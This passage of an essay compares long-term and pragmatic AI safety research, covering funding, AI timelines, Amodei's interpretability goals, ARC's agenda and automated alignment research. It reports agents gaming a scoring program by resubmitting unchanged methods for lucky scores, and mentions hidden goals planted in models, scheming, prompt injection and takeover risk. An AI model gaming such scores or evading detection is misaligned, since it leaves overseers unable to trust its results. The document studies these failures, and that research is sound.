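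It is even harder to find out where the money goes. Arb Research names many funders but gives few amounts. It reports that Google DeepMind's stated spending in 2024 was £1.3 billion, but this covers the whole laboratory and leaves out most of its costs, such as the computation for Gemini. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for Arb Research's review, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The call listed 21 areas, including monitoring a model's activations, estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It shows that a large funder was willing to consider both kinds of work, but not how much money went to each.

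Better figures wouldn't settle whether ambitious work is neglected. It is neglected if another person would do more good there than elsewhere, and judging that takes an estimate of what people can achieve as well as a headcount. In the invented example, 56 people on the long shot was the right number under one estimate of its chance of success and ten too many under another. Two people could accept every number in Arb Research's review and still disagree about where the next researcher should go if only one of them expects ambitious interpretability to work.

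The review's clearest figures are on the size of the field. Safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it examines, and less than 1% at one of them. At a company with 5,000 employees, moving another 1% of staff into safety would add 50 people, about as many as the review assigns to pragmatic interpretability worldwide. In the invented field, adding 50 people and dividing everyone optimally would reduce the risk by another 0.23 points. Correcting a poor split of 30 to 70 among the original 100 would reduce it by only about 0.13 points.

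## Whether there is time for long-term research

The invented field of 100 researchers had no deadline, so a result was worth the same whenever it came. Real researchers may have one, because a ten-year programme could succeed too late to help if AI becomes dangerous within a few years.

### The cost of finishing late

The argument for pragmatic work starts from the possibility that dangerous systems will arrive soon. Ambitious research usually takes longer to become useful, so people should multiply its value by the chance that it will be ready in time.

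How much this matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the chance of it arriving is the same every year, and there is a 50% chance that it arrives within *m* years. The chance that a project lasting *t* years finishes before dangerous AI arrives is then 2^(−*t*/*m*).

| Median wait for dangerous AI | Two-year project is in time | Ten-year project is in time | How many times more the ten-year project must be worth |
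|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 3% | 16 |
| 5 years | 76% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 10 years | 87% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 93% | 71% | 1.3 |

If the median estimate of the time left is five years, a ten-year project is at a serious disadvantage, but people's guesses about a long shot's chance of success can easily differ by more than a factor of three. The deadline is almost enough on its own to rule out the project only if the median is very short.

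The DeepMind team prefers, for this reason, work that will be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes AGI arriving early as the most important possibility to influence. One reason to agree is that if AGI comes later, many other people will have had time to work on the problem. The team accepts that anyone who is confident AGI is far off will feel less urgency.

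The team would want quick feedback even if it had twenty years, and it compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". This is a good reason to want milestones, but some ambitious researchers already have them. Gao can measure whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary, and ARC can compare its estimates with sampling. Only the argument about how much time is left counts against research programmes simply for being long.

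### Amodei's race

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar dates. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*), he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how it worked. He saw a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and he wanted many more people to work on interpretability.

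Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. By his own dates, this could come three to nine years after the systems for which it mattered most. Anthropic had so far found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

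He also announced a nearer goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic reported in a 19 October 2026 update to its safety roadmap that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. This is progress, since Amodei had described such uses as experiments in 2025, but the methods could still miss most problems. The published tests don't suggest that the goal is close. AI agents usually failed to find one model's hidden motive without access to its training data, even when they used Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, because nobody has a list of all the problems a model might have.

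Amodei thinks every advance in interpretability makes models easier to diagnose, so he doesn't see the race with AI capabilities as all or nothing. This puts him closer to the DeepMind team than his talk of an MRI for AI suggests. If partial progress helps, interpretability researchers have good reason to hurry even if they might not fully understand models in time.

### Uncertain dates and extra time

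Forecasts made in 2026 still range from a few years to decades. This uncertainty strengthens the case for long programmes. Someone evenly split between a median wait of three years and one of thirty should give a ten-year project about a 45% chance of finishing in time, with nearly nine-tenths of that chance coming from the thirty-year median. A researcher can therefore take short timelines seriously and still choose work that will probably matter only if those timelines are wrong.

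Governments or companies could also slow AI down. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give the United States and its allies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability work. Without such a lead, he thought competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

Paul Christiano, the returning director who wrote *Returning to ARC*, also wrote *Prosaic AI alignment* in 2016. He expects that even a successful effort to buy time would probably gain months or years, not decades, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. If the median wait for dangerous AI is five years, a two-year delay would raise the chance that the ten-year project finishes in time from 25% to 33%.

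He also doubts that people would use the extra time well. Immediate threats would take up much of their attention, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looked good without being useful. He therefore thinks researchers should do as much of the difficult thinking as they can beforehand.

### What automated researchers can do

AI could help long programmes more than a delay would. If it halved the time the ten-year project needed, the project's chance of finishing in time would rise from 25% to 50%. But if AI also halved the wait for dangerous systems, the chance would still be 25%. The reply works only if automation speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

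In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how much safety research AI agents could already do (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They built teams of five agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team one kind of bad behaviour to reduce. Four other agents first surveyed the published research, and then the five worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, use it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and send the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their results but were not allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers.

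The ten target failures were:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
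- concealing uncertainty

Each team tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved:

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result)

The researchers combined these shares by taking their geometric mean, so a method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. For all ten failures, the team's top method also improved the model's result on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

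According to the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the improvements made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check for lost abilities would have caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

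Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This gives some hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, but the score covered only the same ten failures.

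The agents were much better at searching than at finding new directions. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach. When the researchers required more novel methods, the new method for power seeking did much better in a separate behavioural test, but the one for sycophancy did worse. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. The researchers caught these attempts, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

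### Research without a score

The agents could work so quickly because a program checked whether each attempt was better. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why much of alignment research can't work this way. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors, such as deciding how much a test on current models reveals about future ones.

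Training an agent to satisfy human reviewers doesn't solve this problem because it leaves the mistakes that people miss, as in Wentworth's objection to RLHF. Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems will also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and will produce so much work that people have to check it in a hurry. This could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

They also worry about how people combine results. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that halves the odds that a new model is scheming. If the papers are independent, they reduce the odds by a factor of 1,024. If all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, the true factor could be close to two. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors, but here a company might release a dangerous model first.

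Automated interpretability is somewhere in between. Amodei describes using AI to label millions of features, which people could never do by hand, and hopes to automate the search for circuits too. AI agents have also found hidden goals that researchers planted in models. But researchers can score these agents only because they know what they planted, and nobody knows the correct answers for a whole language model.

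A reader's comment under *Returning to ARC* shows how hard it can be to judge such work. The reader posted an AI-written summary of a tool that had supposedly deduced the accuracy of ARC's 432-weight network from its weights. The summary gave the accuracy as 0.953019, exactly matching the figure from sampling. A sampled figure reliable to six decimal places would take more than 100 billion runs, so the match may mean that both numbers came from the same inputs. The reader had kept the code private, so others couldn't check. ARC's challenge offers a fair test, because a real solution would also have to work on altered copies of the network without using more computation than sampling.

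Automation therefore helps most with research whose results can be scored in a way that is hard to cheat. Pragmatic researchers benefit first, because they already choose tasks they can measure. Some ambitious work also meets these conditions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the development of estimators for new kinds of network "extremely parallelizable", because ARC can assign different kinds to different academics. ARC's more conceptual problems are much harder to delegate.

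For someone choosing what to work on, automation may instead be a reason to favor ambitious research. If cheap AI agents can soon improve any safety score they are given, people will contribute more by working out what to score, which is much of what ambitious research involves. This is a good reason to start foundational work now, but not to assume that AI will finish whatever people don't. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

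### ARC's bet

Christiano announced his return to ARC in August 2026. He planned to focus for the next six months on finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do and using them to detect and correct misalignment. He also wanted to hire a chief of staff and an "automation lead", who would help ARC hand over as much of its technical work to AI as possible. ARC is small for such a plan, with five full-time researchers including Christiano.

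He chose this long shot because he considers it the most promising single backup plan if existing methods fail. He puts the chance that they will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%. In that case, monitoring and better training would only give people more time, and they would still need another approach to work on. He thinks his 2016 description of future AI has held up well and expects the remaining changes to be no larger than those since then, so he thinks researchers can prepare a backup now.

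Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of a takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If success would halve the risk, this is equivalent to raising the chance of success by four percentage points. He admits that one of the main arguments against the project is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, but developers could still fail by applying them badly. In that case, more people working on those methods would do more good.

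His strongest answer to the argument from short timelines is that if ARC's plan fails, there is a significant probability that this will be clear within six to twelve months. A long programme takes much less time on average if its failures can be recognised early. For example, a five-year programme with a 10% chance of success would take up an average of 3.2 years of researchers' time if half of the failures became obvious after one year, and 1.4 years if all of them did.

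ARC's theory has become easier to refute. David Matolcsi (2025) became very sceptical of the plan after working at ARC. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he objected, among other things, that ARC had no clear rule for which facts about a network needed explaining. In a 2026 reply, someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, wrote that ARC's answers were now bolder and "more falsifiable". ARC was once willing to accept a fact such as a queen being worth nine pawns without an explanation. It now expects to explain everything a network does in a self-contained setting such as chess, so it can no longer excuse a failure there by calling something inexplicable.

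An early test can refute the plan but not show that it will work. ARC also has to deal with real-world data, find the structure that training adds to a network, and define what the AI should aim for. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving such structure, and that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". ARC expects to wait years before it can test methods for choosing the AI's aims.

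As of mid-November 2026, the latest post on ARC's blog was *A Mike's-Eye View*, published before Christiano's announcement. In the discussion of that announcement, Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks as exhaustively as it wants, and that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.
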